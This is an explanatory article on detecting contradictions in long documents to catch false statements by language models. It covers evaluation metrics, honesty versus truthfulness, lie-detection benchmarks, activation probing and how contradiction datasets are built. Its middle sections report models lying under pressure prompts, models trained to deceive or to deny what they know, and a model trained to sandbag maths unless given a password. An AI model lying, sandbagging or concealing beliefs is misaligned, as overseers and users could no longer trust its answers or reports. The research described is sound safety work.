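# Detecting Contradictions with Long Contexts to Reduce False Statements by Language Models

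## What is checked, and against what

A large language model generates text in small pieces, each a likely continuation of the text so far. People use such models to summarise reports, answer questions about contracts and hold long conversations, but the fluent output often contains statements that are false or that conflict with the material the model had to work from. Researchers call these failures hallucinations. Contradiction detection can catch some of them. A second program, or the same model with a different prompt, compares each statement with a text and flags the statements that contradict it. Detecting contradictions between two sentences is an old and well-studied problem, but the task gets harder when the text runs to several hundred pages, because the passages needed to show a contradiction may be far apart.

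Suppose a public inquiry publishes a 300-page report on a fire at an industrial plant. According to page 12, engineers replaced a valve on 3 May, and according to page 241, the fire broke out on 28 April of the same year. A language model is given the whole report and writes in its summary, "The engineers had already replaced the valve when the fire broke out." A reader can see that this is wrong only by comparing the two dates, because page 12 doesn't include the date of the fire and page 241 has nothing about the valve.

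Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. English prose averages roughly four tokens to three words. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once, and *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2026) puts the largest recent windows at close to one million. At 400 words a page, the inquiry report comes to about 160,000 tokens, so it fits, but a model with both pages in its window may not connect them.

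### Three relations between a text and a claim

A claim is a single statement from a model's output that can be true or false. The context is the text against which someone checks the claim, such as a document, a set of documents or the conversation so far. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether the context implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither, in which case the claim is unsupported. For example, the inquiry report implies the claim that the engineers replaced the valve after the fire had started, and it contradicts the claim in the summary. The claim that the old valve had corroded is unsupported, provided that no other page is relevant to it.

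In *Finding contradictions in text*, the linguist Marie-Catherine de Marneffe counts two texts as contradictory when an intelligent reader would think it extremely unlikely that both are true at the same time. She found the logician's definition, on which two sentences contradict each other only if no possible world makes both true, too narrow. Readers take "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" to conflict, but the logician's definition doesn't count them as contradictory, since each might have sold the other a boat. The claim about the valve needs the looser standard too. The engineers might have replaced the valve in March and again on 3 May, which would make both pages and the claim true, but nobody would read the report that way without some sign of an earlier replacement.

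The looser standard applies only when the two texts concern the same event. Under De Marneffe's guidelines, annotators assume that matching noun phrases refer to the same thing unless there is evidence against it. A report of "at least 28" deaths in a ferry collision therefore contradicts a report of 100 or more deaths in a ferry sinking, while two bomb attacks on Iraqi police stations, one in Mosul and one south of Baghdad, count as separate events and their relation is left undetermined. This default is sensible for two short passages but much riskier for 300 pages about a plant that may have dozens of valves. A detector (any system that takes a context and a claim and returns a verdict or a score) can easily attach the right date to the wrong valve and report a contradiction where there is none.

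The evidence for a contradiction is the set of passages that together establish it. In an example from Sileo, the context is "Everyone who is happy is rich", "Mary is happy" and "Nina is rich", and the claim is "Mary is not rich". The first two sentences together contradict the claim, though neither does alone, and the sentence about Nina is irrelevant. Sileo counts a sentence as necessary if deleting it removes the contradiction. By this test, pages 12 and 241 are both necessary. A program that checks the report one page at a time, carrying nothing over, will therefore find correctly that neither page alone settles the claim, but will miss that the report as a whole contradicts it.

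### Contradicted or merely unsupported

If the report contradicts a claim, either the claim or the report is mistaken. If the report neither supports nor contradicts the claim, the claim may well be true, and another source might settle it. Showing a contradiction also takes much less reading than showing a lack of support. Two pages are enough to refute the claim about the valve, but someone has to read all 300 to show that nothing in the report supports the claim about corrosion.

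Many hallucination benchmarks nevertheless drop this distinction. *HalluGuard* (2025) defines claims that directly contradict a document separately from claims whose truth depends on outside knowledge, but labels both "hallucinated". *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) observes that such binary labels are common, and lists exceptions including AttrScore, a dataset that separates attributable, extrapolatory and contradictory statements. The technical terms are also used inconsistently. In the older usage, which *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) follows, an "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the source and an "extrinsic" one adds something the source does not support. But according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the benchmark HalluLens has redefined "intrinsic" to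 cover any response that the information supplied with the question fails to support, so the claim about corrosion is extrinsic in the older usage but intrinsic under HalluLens's definition.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured what happens when the two faults share a label. They wrote down two rules for deciding whether an answer *a* counts as a hallucination, given a reference answer *R*:

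- Faithfulness: *a* is a hallucination if it contains any claim that *R* does not imply.
- Factual correctness: *a* is a hallucination if it contains a claim that *R* contradicts, or a specific factual claim that is untrue.

The rules agree on most answers, but a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference fails only under the faithfulness rule. The researchers took 300 questions from three public datasets, had three small language models answer each one, and asked a human annotator to label the 900 answers by the second rule. They then gave the same answers to seven LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to act as detectors.

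The most lopsided result came from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, judging answers by Mistral-7B. The annotator had accepted 147 of those 300 answers. Under a prompt in the style of the faithfulness rule, the judge flagged 144 of the 147, and its chance-corrected agreement with the annotator was 0.02, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. A prompt that spelled out the second rule reduced the wrong flags to 40 and raised the agreement to 0.62, but the judge then missed 17 hallucinations, having missed none before. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, wrongly flagged 28 of the same answers under the first prompt and 24 under the second, so the effect of a vague instruction depends on how a given judge interprets it. Removing the added detail from the answers also reduced the share of sound answers wrongly flagged under the faithfulness prompt, from 52.9% to 23.2%.

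The references in these datasets are only a few words long, so almost any elaboration goes beyond them. A 300-page report covers far more, so the effect is probably smaller there. Valjakka and colleagues also accept that faithfulness is often the right target for summarising a document. But researchers should not apply one rule in a benchmark and report the result as if they had applied the other.

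### A document, the model's own words, the world

A claim can conflict with the context that a user supplies, such as the inquiry report, with the rest of the same text, or with facts about the world. The taxonomy in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes all three. Its example of the second is a passage that first says a novel resulted from a promise to a dying man and then says it resulted from a bet between two friends. This is a self-contradiction, a contradiction between two statements in the same text or by the same speaker. A model can contradict itself within a paragraph or across a conversation.

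The first two checks need only text already at hand. The third needs the facts, which in practice means fetching another document and trusting it. The taxonomy's own example of a conflict with the world illustrates the problem. In it, a model wrongly states that 19 member states of the European Union use the euro, and the correct number is given as 20. That number was right from January 2023, when Croatia adopted the currency, until January 2026, when Bulgaria did, so the reference answer is now out of date.

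A claim can contradict a document and still be true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the context says Google was founded in 2001 and a model answers 1998. The answer is true but contradicts the context. Likewise, if "3 May" on page 12 is a misprint for "3 March", the summary is right about the valve and the report is wrong. A detector that flags the claim is still working correctly, because its task is to find conflicts, but the conflict alone doesn't show which side is mistaken.

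### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose that a detector goes through 1,000 claims, of which 100 contradict their context.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim contradicts the context | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Claim does not | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real contradictions that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound claims wrongly flagged, 90 of 900, or 10%. (For this count a claim is sound if it does not contradict the context, even if nothing supports it.) F1 combines the first two measures into one number, their harmonic mean:

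F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.59

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 89% for the detector in the table. A detector that never flagged anything would get 90%. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of flagging nothing by computing the share of right verdicts separately for each of the two groups of claims, then averaging the two shares. The detector in the table gets (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%, and the one that flags nothing gets 50%.

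Precision depends heavily on how common contradictions are. Given 500 contradictory claims and 500 sound ones, the same detector makes 400 right flags and 50 wrong ones, so its precision rises to 89%. The share of contradictions varies widely between test sets. About half the documents in ContraDoc contain self-contradictions. In the benchmark of 2,035 scientific claims that *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) assembles, only 7.5% contradict their source. All the contradicted claims in that benchmark come from one older dataset and all the claims without enough evidence come from another, so a system could tell the two labels apart by recognising each dataset's style, without checking whether any claim contradicts its source.

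### From sentence pairs to honest models

Research on detecting contradictions began with pairs of short texts. De Marneffe credits Condoravdi and colleagues with arguing in 2003 that a system that understands text must recognise contradiction as well as implication, and Harabagiu and colleagues with the first experimental results, in 2006. Their system reached 76% accuracy on a balanced set of pairs where the conflict came from an explicit negation, and 63% where a paraphrase had replaced the negation. In the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges, a series of competitions from the same decade, systems at first had to decide only whether one text followed from another. A pilot alongside the third challenge, in 2007, split the negative answers into "NO" for contradictions and "UNKNOWN" for everything else. In earlier data from the series, about 30% of the pairs with negative answers had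 been contradictions.

A year later, in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) sorted contradictions by type and argued that a detector must first establish whether two texts describe the same event. Opposite words, negations and mismatched numbers are the easier types. The harder ones depend on sentence structure or on knowledge of the world, such as knowing that rockets defused by police did not injure 100 people. The valve and the fire fall somewhere between the two, because the dates are plain but conflict only if the reader knows what "already" means.

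Researchers began using document-length contexts around 2021. *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) lists several inference datasets from 2021 and 2022 that pair a claim with a whole document, as well as a 2021 collection of Wikipedia articles that carried the site's "self-contradictory" tag.

Also in 2021, contradiction acquired a second use, in research on the safety of AI systems. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separated two properties that ordinary speech tends to run together. A truthful system avoids stating falsehoods. An honest system avoids asserting anything it does not believe. In their notation, with *S* for any statement:

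- Truthful: for all *S*, states(*S*) ⇒ is_true(*S*)
- Honest: for all *S*, states(*S*) ⇒ believes(*S*)

A system that believes the Earth is flat and says so is honest but untruthful. If it still believes this but says the Earth is round to do better in a science quiz, it is truthful but dishonest. A system that never states anything counts as both honest and truthful, so Evans and colleagues want developers to pursue usefulness as well. They recommend truthfulness as the standard to enforce, partly because an evaluator can check whether a statement is true without knowing what the system believes.

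No system can be right about everything, so their standard singles out negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Feasibility depends on the information available to the system and on what AI systems of the time can do. The model that summarised the inquiry report had both dates in its input. If the report is correct, the model's claim about the valve is negligent to the extent that current models can connect two passages 229 pages apart.

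In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) considered honesty instead. They proposed that researchers build evaluations that catch models being inconsistent, because a model that contradicts itself has asserted something it doesn't believe. Evans made the same point in a call for research proposals, writing that an honest system that outputs "The Earth is round" will not say the opposite later in the conversation. Both arguments assume that there is a fact about what the model believes, and Evans conceded that it was unclear what this could mean for models of the time, such as GPT-3.

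## What a contradiction shows about truth and honesty

The summary of the inquiry report conflicts with pages 12 and 241 taken together, so at least one of three statements must be false: the sentence in the summary, the date on page 12 or the date on page 241. Blaming the summary takes a further premise, and the full argument has this form:

1. The claim and the evidence cannot all be true.
2. The evidence is true.
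3. Therefore the claim is false.

A detector supplies only the first premise. If its verdict is correct, the claim is false in every case where the evidence is true, so

P(claim is false) ≥ P(evidence is true)

The left side can be larger because a claim and the evidence against it may both be false. If the engineers never replaced the valve, page 12 and the summary are both wrong. The right side tends to shrink as the evidence depends on more passages. If each date has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that both are correct may be as low as 98%.

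The conflict itself is also some reason to doubt the evidence, and the probability on the right has to reflect that. Suppose that a reference work has the correct answer to 99% of a set of yes/no questions, that a model answers 90% of them correctly from its own knowledge, and that their errors are independent. In the cases where the two disagree, the reference work is right with probability

(0.99 × 0.10) / (0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) = 0.92

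If the model also gets 99% right, the figure drops to 0.50. So the more a model knows, the less a conflict with a given document counts against it. This doesn't apply to a model whose only source was the inquiry report. Such a model could correct a misprint only by luck, so if it disagrees with the report, it most likely misread it.

The detector's errors weaken the conclusion further. The detector in the earlier table had a precision of 47%, so even when the evidence is beyond doubt, we can conclude only that a flagged claim has at least a 47% chance of being false.

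If the date on page 12 is a misprint, the check will pass a summary that copies the error and flag one that gives the correct date. Even a perfect detector would do this, so the only remedy is a more accurate context.

### How many statements must be false

If a model's output contradicts itself, at least one statement in it is false, regardless of the quality of any outside document. Suppose a model writes 40 numbered statements, and a detector correctly finds that statement 3 conflicts with 17 and 29, and that 8 conflicts with 31. Each conflicting pair contains at least one false statement, so the minimum number of false statements is the size of the smallest set that includes at least one member of every pair. Here the minimum is two, because statement 3 belongs to the first two pairs and the third pair needs either 8 or 31.

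Here the set {3, 8} includes a statement from every contradictory pair. No single statement is enough, because the pairs 3–17 and 8–31 have no statement in common. So at least two of the 40 statements, or 5%, are false. Finding the smallest such set is called the minimum vertex cover problem, and solving it exactly can take very long when many contradictions overlap. Counting pairs that share no statement is quicker and also gives a minimum of two here, but this bound is sometimes weaker.

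The bound doesn't identify which statements are false. They could be 3 and 8, or 3 and 31, or 17, 29 and 8. Statement 3 looks the most suspicious because one error there would explain two conflicts, but 17 and 29 might repeat the same mistake. The conflicts also don't limit how many statements could be false. If statement 3 dates the repair to 3 May and statement 17 dates it to 5 May, both could be wrong, since the true date may be 7 May. All 40 statements could be false. Checking pairs can also miss conflicts that appear only when three statements are combined, as in Sileo's example about Mary, and those could raise the bound.

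A similar bound holds for rates. Ask a model a long list of yes/no questions, then ask them all again in a fresh conversation. Let *c* be the share of questions on which the two answers contradict each other, and *b* the share on which both are wrong. A contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, and a pair of the second kind contains two, so the average error rate *e* over the two rounds is

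*e* = (*c* + 2*b*) / 2 = *c*/2 + *b*

Since *b* cannot be negative, the error rate is at least half the contradiction rate. If 18% of the questions get contradictory answers, at least 9% of all answers are wrong. The true figure depends on *b*, and comparing the answers reveals nothing about *b*. Three models with the same error rate of 10% can produce very different contradiction rates:

| How the errors fall | Contradiction rate *c* | Both answers wrong *b* | Error rate that *c* guarantees |
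|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same question twice | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Independently in each round | 18% | 1% | 9% |
| On the same questions both times | 0% | 10% | 0% |

If errors are independent and occur at the same rate *e* in both rounds, the contradiction rate is *c* = 2*e*(1 − *e*), because a contradiction requires one right answer and one wrong one, in either order. A model that is wrong 10% of the time therefore contradicts itself as often as one that is wrong 90% of the time, with *c* = 0.18 for both.

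### Falsehoods that never conflict

The last row of the table is the troublesome case, and there are good reasons to expect it. A model may get a question wrong by chance, or it may have learned the wrong answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues observed in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) that a model trained to imitate human writing may learn to output common misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception will give the same false answer each time. Asking a model the same question ten times instead of twice exposes more of its chance errors but none of its learned ones. Training a model to be consistent could also make it repeat an error that it previously made only by chance.

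People can be consistently wrong too. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The annotators' labels never contradicted each other by ranking post A above post B and also B above A, yet only 60% of them were right on the test set, where guessing would get 50%.

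Comparing a model's statements with an outside text can catch a fixed error, unless the text contains the same error. For example, an encyclopedia article that repeats a popular myth won't contradict a model that learned the myth from similar articles.

### From inconsistency to dishonesty

The case against a model's honesty needs more premises than the case against its accuracy. Spelled out, the inference that Hendrycks and colleagues draw from inconsistency is:

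1. A model asserted *S* on one occasion and not-*S* on another.
2. An honest system asserts only what it believes.
3. The model never believes both *S* and not-*S*.
4. The model's belief about *S* was the same on both occasions.
5. Therefore it was dishonest on at least one of them.

The fourth premise often fails. A user may paste in page 241 halfway through a conversation, and the model may then correctly take back what it said about the valve. The model can also have less information for its second answer than for its first, because the software dropped the early part of a long conversation to make room or because the model overlooked a passage still in its context window. A person in that position would have forgotten something rather than lied. Wikipedia articles also contradict themselves, and the two statements may come from different editors who were both sincere.

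Chance also produces contradictions. The software that runs a language model usually draws each token at random, according to probabilities that the model computes. If a model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" otherwise, two runs will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), though nothing about the model has changed. The charge of dishonesty still has some merit here, because if 0.8 is the model's degree of confidence, the honest answer is "probably", and a flat "yes" overstates it. But overconfidence is a different fault from asserting something one believes is false.

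In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treated whether models have beliefs as an empirical question. They inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interpreted it as a degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted the model's answers to new prompts. This description was useful for highly capable models, and its predictions generally improved with capability. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious. It distinguishes the strength of a single belief from its stability within a wider system of beliefs, and reports little exact coherence in the models it examines. Both findings can be true, because a model may have fairly settled views on two questions even if those views are inconsistent with each other. This makes premise 3 of the argument above doubtful as well, since a model with loosely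 connected beliefs may sincerely assert two incompatible things.

### Comparing answers with and without pressure

Researchers measuring lying have dealt with these objections by first establishing that the model has a stable belief, then looking for a statement that contradicts it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 test cases written for this purpose. Each has a proposition whose truth is known (for example, that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%), neutral questions about it, and a "pressure prompt". The pressure prompt sets up a situation, such as drafting a press statement, in which a false answer would be convenient.

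Ren and colleagues ask the model a neutral question three times, and for yes/no propositions they add two indirect questions about related details. If all the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief *B*. They then apply the pressure prompt, and an LLM judge identifies the value *S* that the response asserts for the proposition. A response counts as a lie if *S* ≠ *B*. The definition of a lie also requires an intent to make someone accept *S*, but they don't test for this separately and rely on the scenarios to imply it. The pipeline's verdicts matched their own 86.4% of the time on 150 cases they labelled by hand.

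If a model's neutral answers conflict with each other, Ren and colleagues record "no belief" and don't count a lie, whatever the model says under pressure. This reverses the inference that Hendrycks and colleagues drew, because it treats a contradiction between neutral answers as a reason not to call the model dishonest. Only a contradiction between a stable neutral answer and one given under pressure counts as evidence of dishonesty.

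*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six types of pressure prompt in MASK. Some prompts give the model specific facts in private and encourage it to tell the user something else. Unlike the other cases, these have no neutral questions, because the facts are already in the prompt. A contradiction with the context is therefore treated as a contradiction with a belief. That is reasonable for a short prompt but would not be for the inquiry report, where a model may have failed to connect the two dates.

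Ren and colleagues tested 30 models that were current in early 2025. Among the ten prominent models in their table, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). Part of the second correlation may come from the scoring, which counts a model as not lying when it has no consistent belief to contradict. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, so they had more chances to be scored as lying.

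To check the labels, the researchers followed GPT-4o's responses with a question meant to release it from the role it had been playing. Its reports of whether it had lied agreed with the pipeline in 83.6% of the clear cases. This is some evidence that the pipeline detects something other than ordinary error, although the self-reports come from the same model.

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, also uses a model's repeated neutral answers to identify lies. According to EleutherAI, a research group that competed in a July 2026 lie-detection contest modelled on the collection, the researchers query a model several times without pressure and label a response a lie if it contradicts the belief the model consistently states. The collection includes models instructed to lie and models trained to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report that two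 established kinds of detector had balanced accuracy close to chance in many of the collection's settings. One kind reads a model's internal activity, and the other reads its answers to unrelated follow-up questions.

Low scores like these can mean that the detectors are poor or that the labels are wrong. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute suspect that the labels are partly to blame. A model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim or learned the response as a reflex. They looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly concealed. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, had the same worry about one of their own test models,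 a version of Claude trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. They conceded that its beliefs might depend on the context, so that none of them was its general view. But when they showed the model its own solutions, still without the password, it could tell the false ones from the correct ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Cooney and colleagues looked for stronger evidence of a model's beliefs by checking whether it uses the relevant information in other tasks. They trained one model to assume that the user is female and to deny knowing the user's sex. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form of the verb and, in its written reasoning, justified the choice by citing the user's sex. When asked directly, it denied having any information. They built 13 such models and tried four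 detectors on them. Three detectors used internal activity or output probabilities. Their median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on these 13. The fourth, a judge that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief, which favours that detector.

This selection is hard to avoid because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a kind of lie detection, so the test set includes only lies that some method can expose. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue more generally that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

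A detector can also do well on these tests without access to the tested model's beliefs. EleutherAI's main method in the 2026 contest had a second model answer each question from its own knowledge, then judge whether the first model's reply contained anything false or misleading. The method reached an average AUROC of 0.926 on the contest's validation data. EleutherAI acknowledges that one could reasonably question how far this is lie detection. The lies in such datasets are mostly false factual claims, so a good fact-checker will find them, but it will flag sincere mistakes just as readily.

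In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. They compare an honest system with one that gives whatever answer its human evaluators would judge true. The two give the same answers as long as the evaluators are right, so no feedback on those answers can favour the honest one. Their answers differ later, on questions that the evaluators get wrong. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce an honest system. Both systems could be perfectly consistent, in which case checking their answers for contradictions would not distinguish them either.

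### Looking for truth in consistency alone

A language model's internal activity might show what it believes if its outputs can't. The model turns each text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces an answer. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a way to tell from the activations whether a statement is true without using examples already labeled true or false. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

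The method takes a yes/no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "No" (*x*⁻). It records the model's activations for both texts and subtracts the average for all "Yes" texts from the one and the average for all "No" texts from the other, so that the final word alone no longer tells them apart. A probe, which is a small classifier, then converts each set of activations into a number *p* between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise, on average over all the questions,

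[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always assigning a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. The total is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, and 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1.

Burns and colleagues tried CCS on six models and ten datasets. One model had trained on most of the test material. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct labels. The result most relevant to honesty came from prompts that began with a series of wrong answers. These reduced the accuracy of one model's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations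 seemed to carry the right answer even when the model's output was wrong.

The formula doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups is the true one. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the probe consistent, just as error rates of 0.1 and 0.9 give the same contradiction rate. For evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored better on the test set, and suggested that statements joined by "and" could identify the true group without labels.

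In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues raised a more serious objection. They proved that any yes/no property of the questions fits the formula as well as truth does. For example, suppose half of a set of film reviews have the word "Banana" added and the rest have "Shed". A probe that outputs *p*(*x*⁺) = 1 and *p*(*x*⁻) = 0 for "Shed", and the reverse for "Banana", makes both terms of the formula zero. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that training would find it or that a simple probe could represent it, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested this on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. With the extra words, CCS fell from high accuracy to chance at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by "Banana" and "Shed".

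More realistic distractions had a similar effect. When the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was favourable. In another experiment, Alice gave wrong answers only about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, matched her answers about companies and were accurate on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS mostly agreed with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which the data vary most, without using consistency. This suggests that CCS had found truth in the original datasets because truth was the most prominent difference there.

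Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more rules of logic would exclude the impostors, since a capable model can represent what other people believe, and the beliefs of a political group or a fictional character may satisfy the same rules. They concede that they can't be sure their probes tracked Alice's opinion. In the first experiment with her, the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer.

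Later work has mostly supported the objection. In 2024, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposed grouping the activations and normalising each group separately to reduce the effect of distracting features. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) notes that one would expect every yes/no variable to have the consistency property, and finds that training doesn't reliably produce a good probe on some datasets.

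The strongest positive result comes from a method that asks for more than consistency. Wen and colleagues had a model label a whole dataset, searching for labels that maximise

*U* = *α* × (mutual predictability) − (number of inconsistent pairs)

where mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can infer each label from all the others, and *α* sets its weight. Models trained on the resulting labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones, both at recognising common misconceptions and at checking solutions to school mathematics problems. On the blog posts, where the annotators had reached 60%, the method reached 80%. The logical rules were very simple, for example that two different answers to a problem can't both be correct, and they served mainly to stop the model from giving everything the same label. The method did no better than chance when the researchers decided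 that the better of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun, a preference that no model could have guessed.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, then tested CCS and a range of related methods on data with added distractions. When the prompt for a mathematics problem indicated that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, all but one family of methods labelled the statements more by political leaning than by truth. The models were fairly small, with 8 billion parameters in these experiments, and the researchers replaced Wen and colleagues' search with a less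 compute-intensive procedure that had produced labels of similar accuracy. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods where they have no correct labels to check the results against.

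## How labelled examples are made

To measure a detector's recall and false-positive rate, researchers need texts whose contradictions they already know. Finding every contradiction in the inquiry report by hand would take far too long. At 20 sentences a page, it has 6,000 sentences and almost 18 million pairs of sentences, and some contradictions involve three sentences. Researchers therefore write contradictions into documents, ask people who have just read a long text to write true and false claims about it, or use a program to search for contradictions and then check its findings by hand.

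### Inserting a contradiction

The ContraDoc dataset by Li and colleagues contains 449 documents with one inserted contradiction each and 442 documents without one. They are news articles, stories and Wikipedia articles of 100 to 2,200 tokens, so the longest would fill about four pages of the inquiry report. Li and colleagues made the contradictory documents in four steps:

1. GPT-4 picks several statements from a document and writes a contradictory version of each. The model tends to change only a few words, so it also writes a second version in different wording.
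2. A program produces up to four edited documents per statement. It either adds one of the two versions to the text or puts it in place of the original statement.
3. Automatic filters reject clumsy edits. One filter measures how well a language model can predict the document's words, and rejects an edit that makes the document noticeably harder to predict. Another uses BERT, an older language model, to check that the new sentence fits between its neighbours.
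4. Two people read the edited document with the original statement and its contradiction highlighted. They judge whether the contradiction is real, then record its type and how far apart the two statements are.

The filter on predictability uses perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens *w*₁ to *w*_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(*w*ᵢ | the tokens before *w*ᵢ) )

where *P* is the probability that the language model gives to each token. Fluent, predictable text has low perplexity.

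Adding a statement and replacing one can create different kinds of contradiction. Page 12 of the inquiry report says the engineers replaced the valve on 3 May. If someone adds "The engineers replaced the valve on 9 June" elsewhere in the report, the two dates conflict directly. If they change the date on page 12 to 20 April, the report stays consistent unless another page depends on the old date. For example, if the fire happened between 20 April and 3 May, and page 180 says the old valve was still in place during the fire, then the new date, the date of the fire and page 180 can't all be correct, though any two of them are compatible. ContraDoc has 271 contradictions made by replacement and 178 made by addition.

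Some edits fail to create a contradiction. When both annotators agreed that an edit had failed, Li and colleagues put the document in the consistent group. These documents are useful test cases because a detector that merely recognises edited sentences will wrongly flag them.

The annotators sorted the contradictions into eight types: negation, numbers, attributes of an event, opinions, emotions, relationships, facts about the world, and cause and effect. Some of the published examples are weaker than others. In the example for cause and effect, a narrator slams a door and it then opens, which could happen if the door bounced. The example of a donor who donated her kidney and never donated it is stronger, because both statements cannot be true.

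Li and colleagues tested four models in 2023. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models on the same documents. In both studies, the models had to identify whether a document contradicted itself and, if so, quote the contradictory sentences.

| Model | Results published | Contradictory documents flagged | Consistent documents wrongly flagged | Contradictory documents flagged with the inserted sentence quoted |
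|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 41% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 38% | 6% | 36% |
| PaLM 2 | 2023 | 82% | 76% | 34% |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 95% | 98% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 2026 | 76% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 (90B) | 2026 | 62% | 25% | 41% |

Llama 2 has the best recall in the table, but it flagged nearly everything and rarely quoted the right sentence. GPT-4o quoted the inserted sentence more often than GPT-4, but it also raised many more false alarms. The last column is only roughly comparable between the two years because the researchers used different rules for matching a quotation to a sentence. Neither set of results covers current models.

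The scores also depend on what the model is asked. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 only for a yes or no, it flagged 8% of the contradictory documents. When they told it that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences, the inserted sentence was among them 70% of the time, compared with 16% for random choice. When they gave it one of the two conflicting sentences and asked for the other, it was right 77% of the time, so much of the difficulty lay in deciding which sentences to compare.

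The mix of examples in a dataset can make test results misleading. In the five-sentence test, GPT-4 found 89% of the contradictions whose two statements were more than four sentences apart, but only 51% of those within a single sentence. Distance is unlikely to make contradictions easier to find. Li and colleagues suggest that the distant contradictions included more of the easy types. GPT-4 found 88% of numerical contradictions and 50% of emotional ones, and the types were unevenly spread across the documents.

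### Scoring the evidence as well as the verdict

A detector can flag the right document for the wrong reason, which is why Tan and colleagues score the quoted sentences separately. Let *E* be the set of sentences labelled as evidence and *Ê* the set that the detector quotes. For each contradictory document they compute:

- Evidence hit: 1 if *Ê* includes every sentence in *E*, and 0 otherwise.
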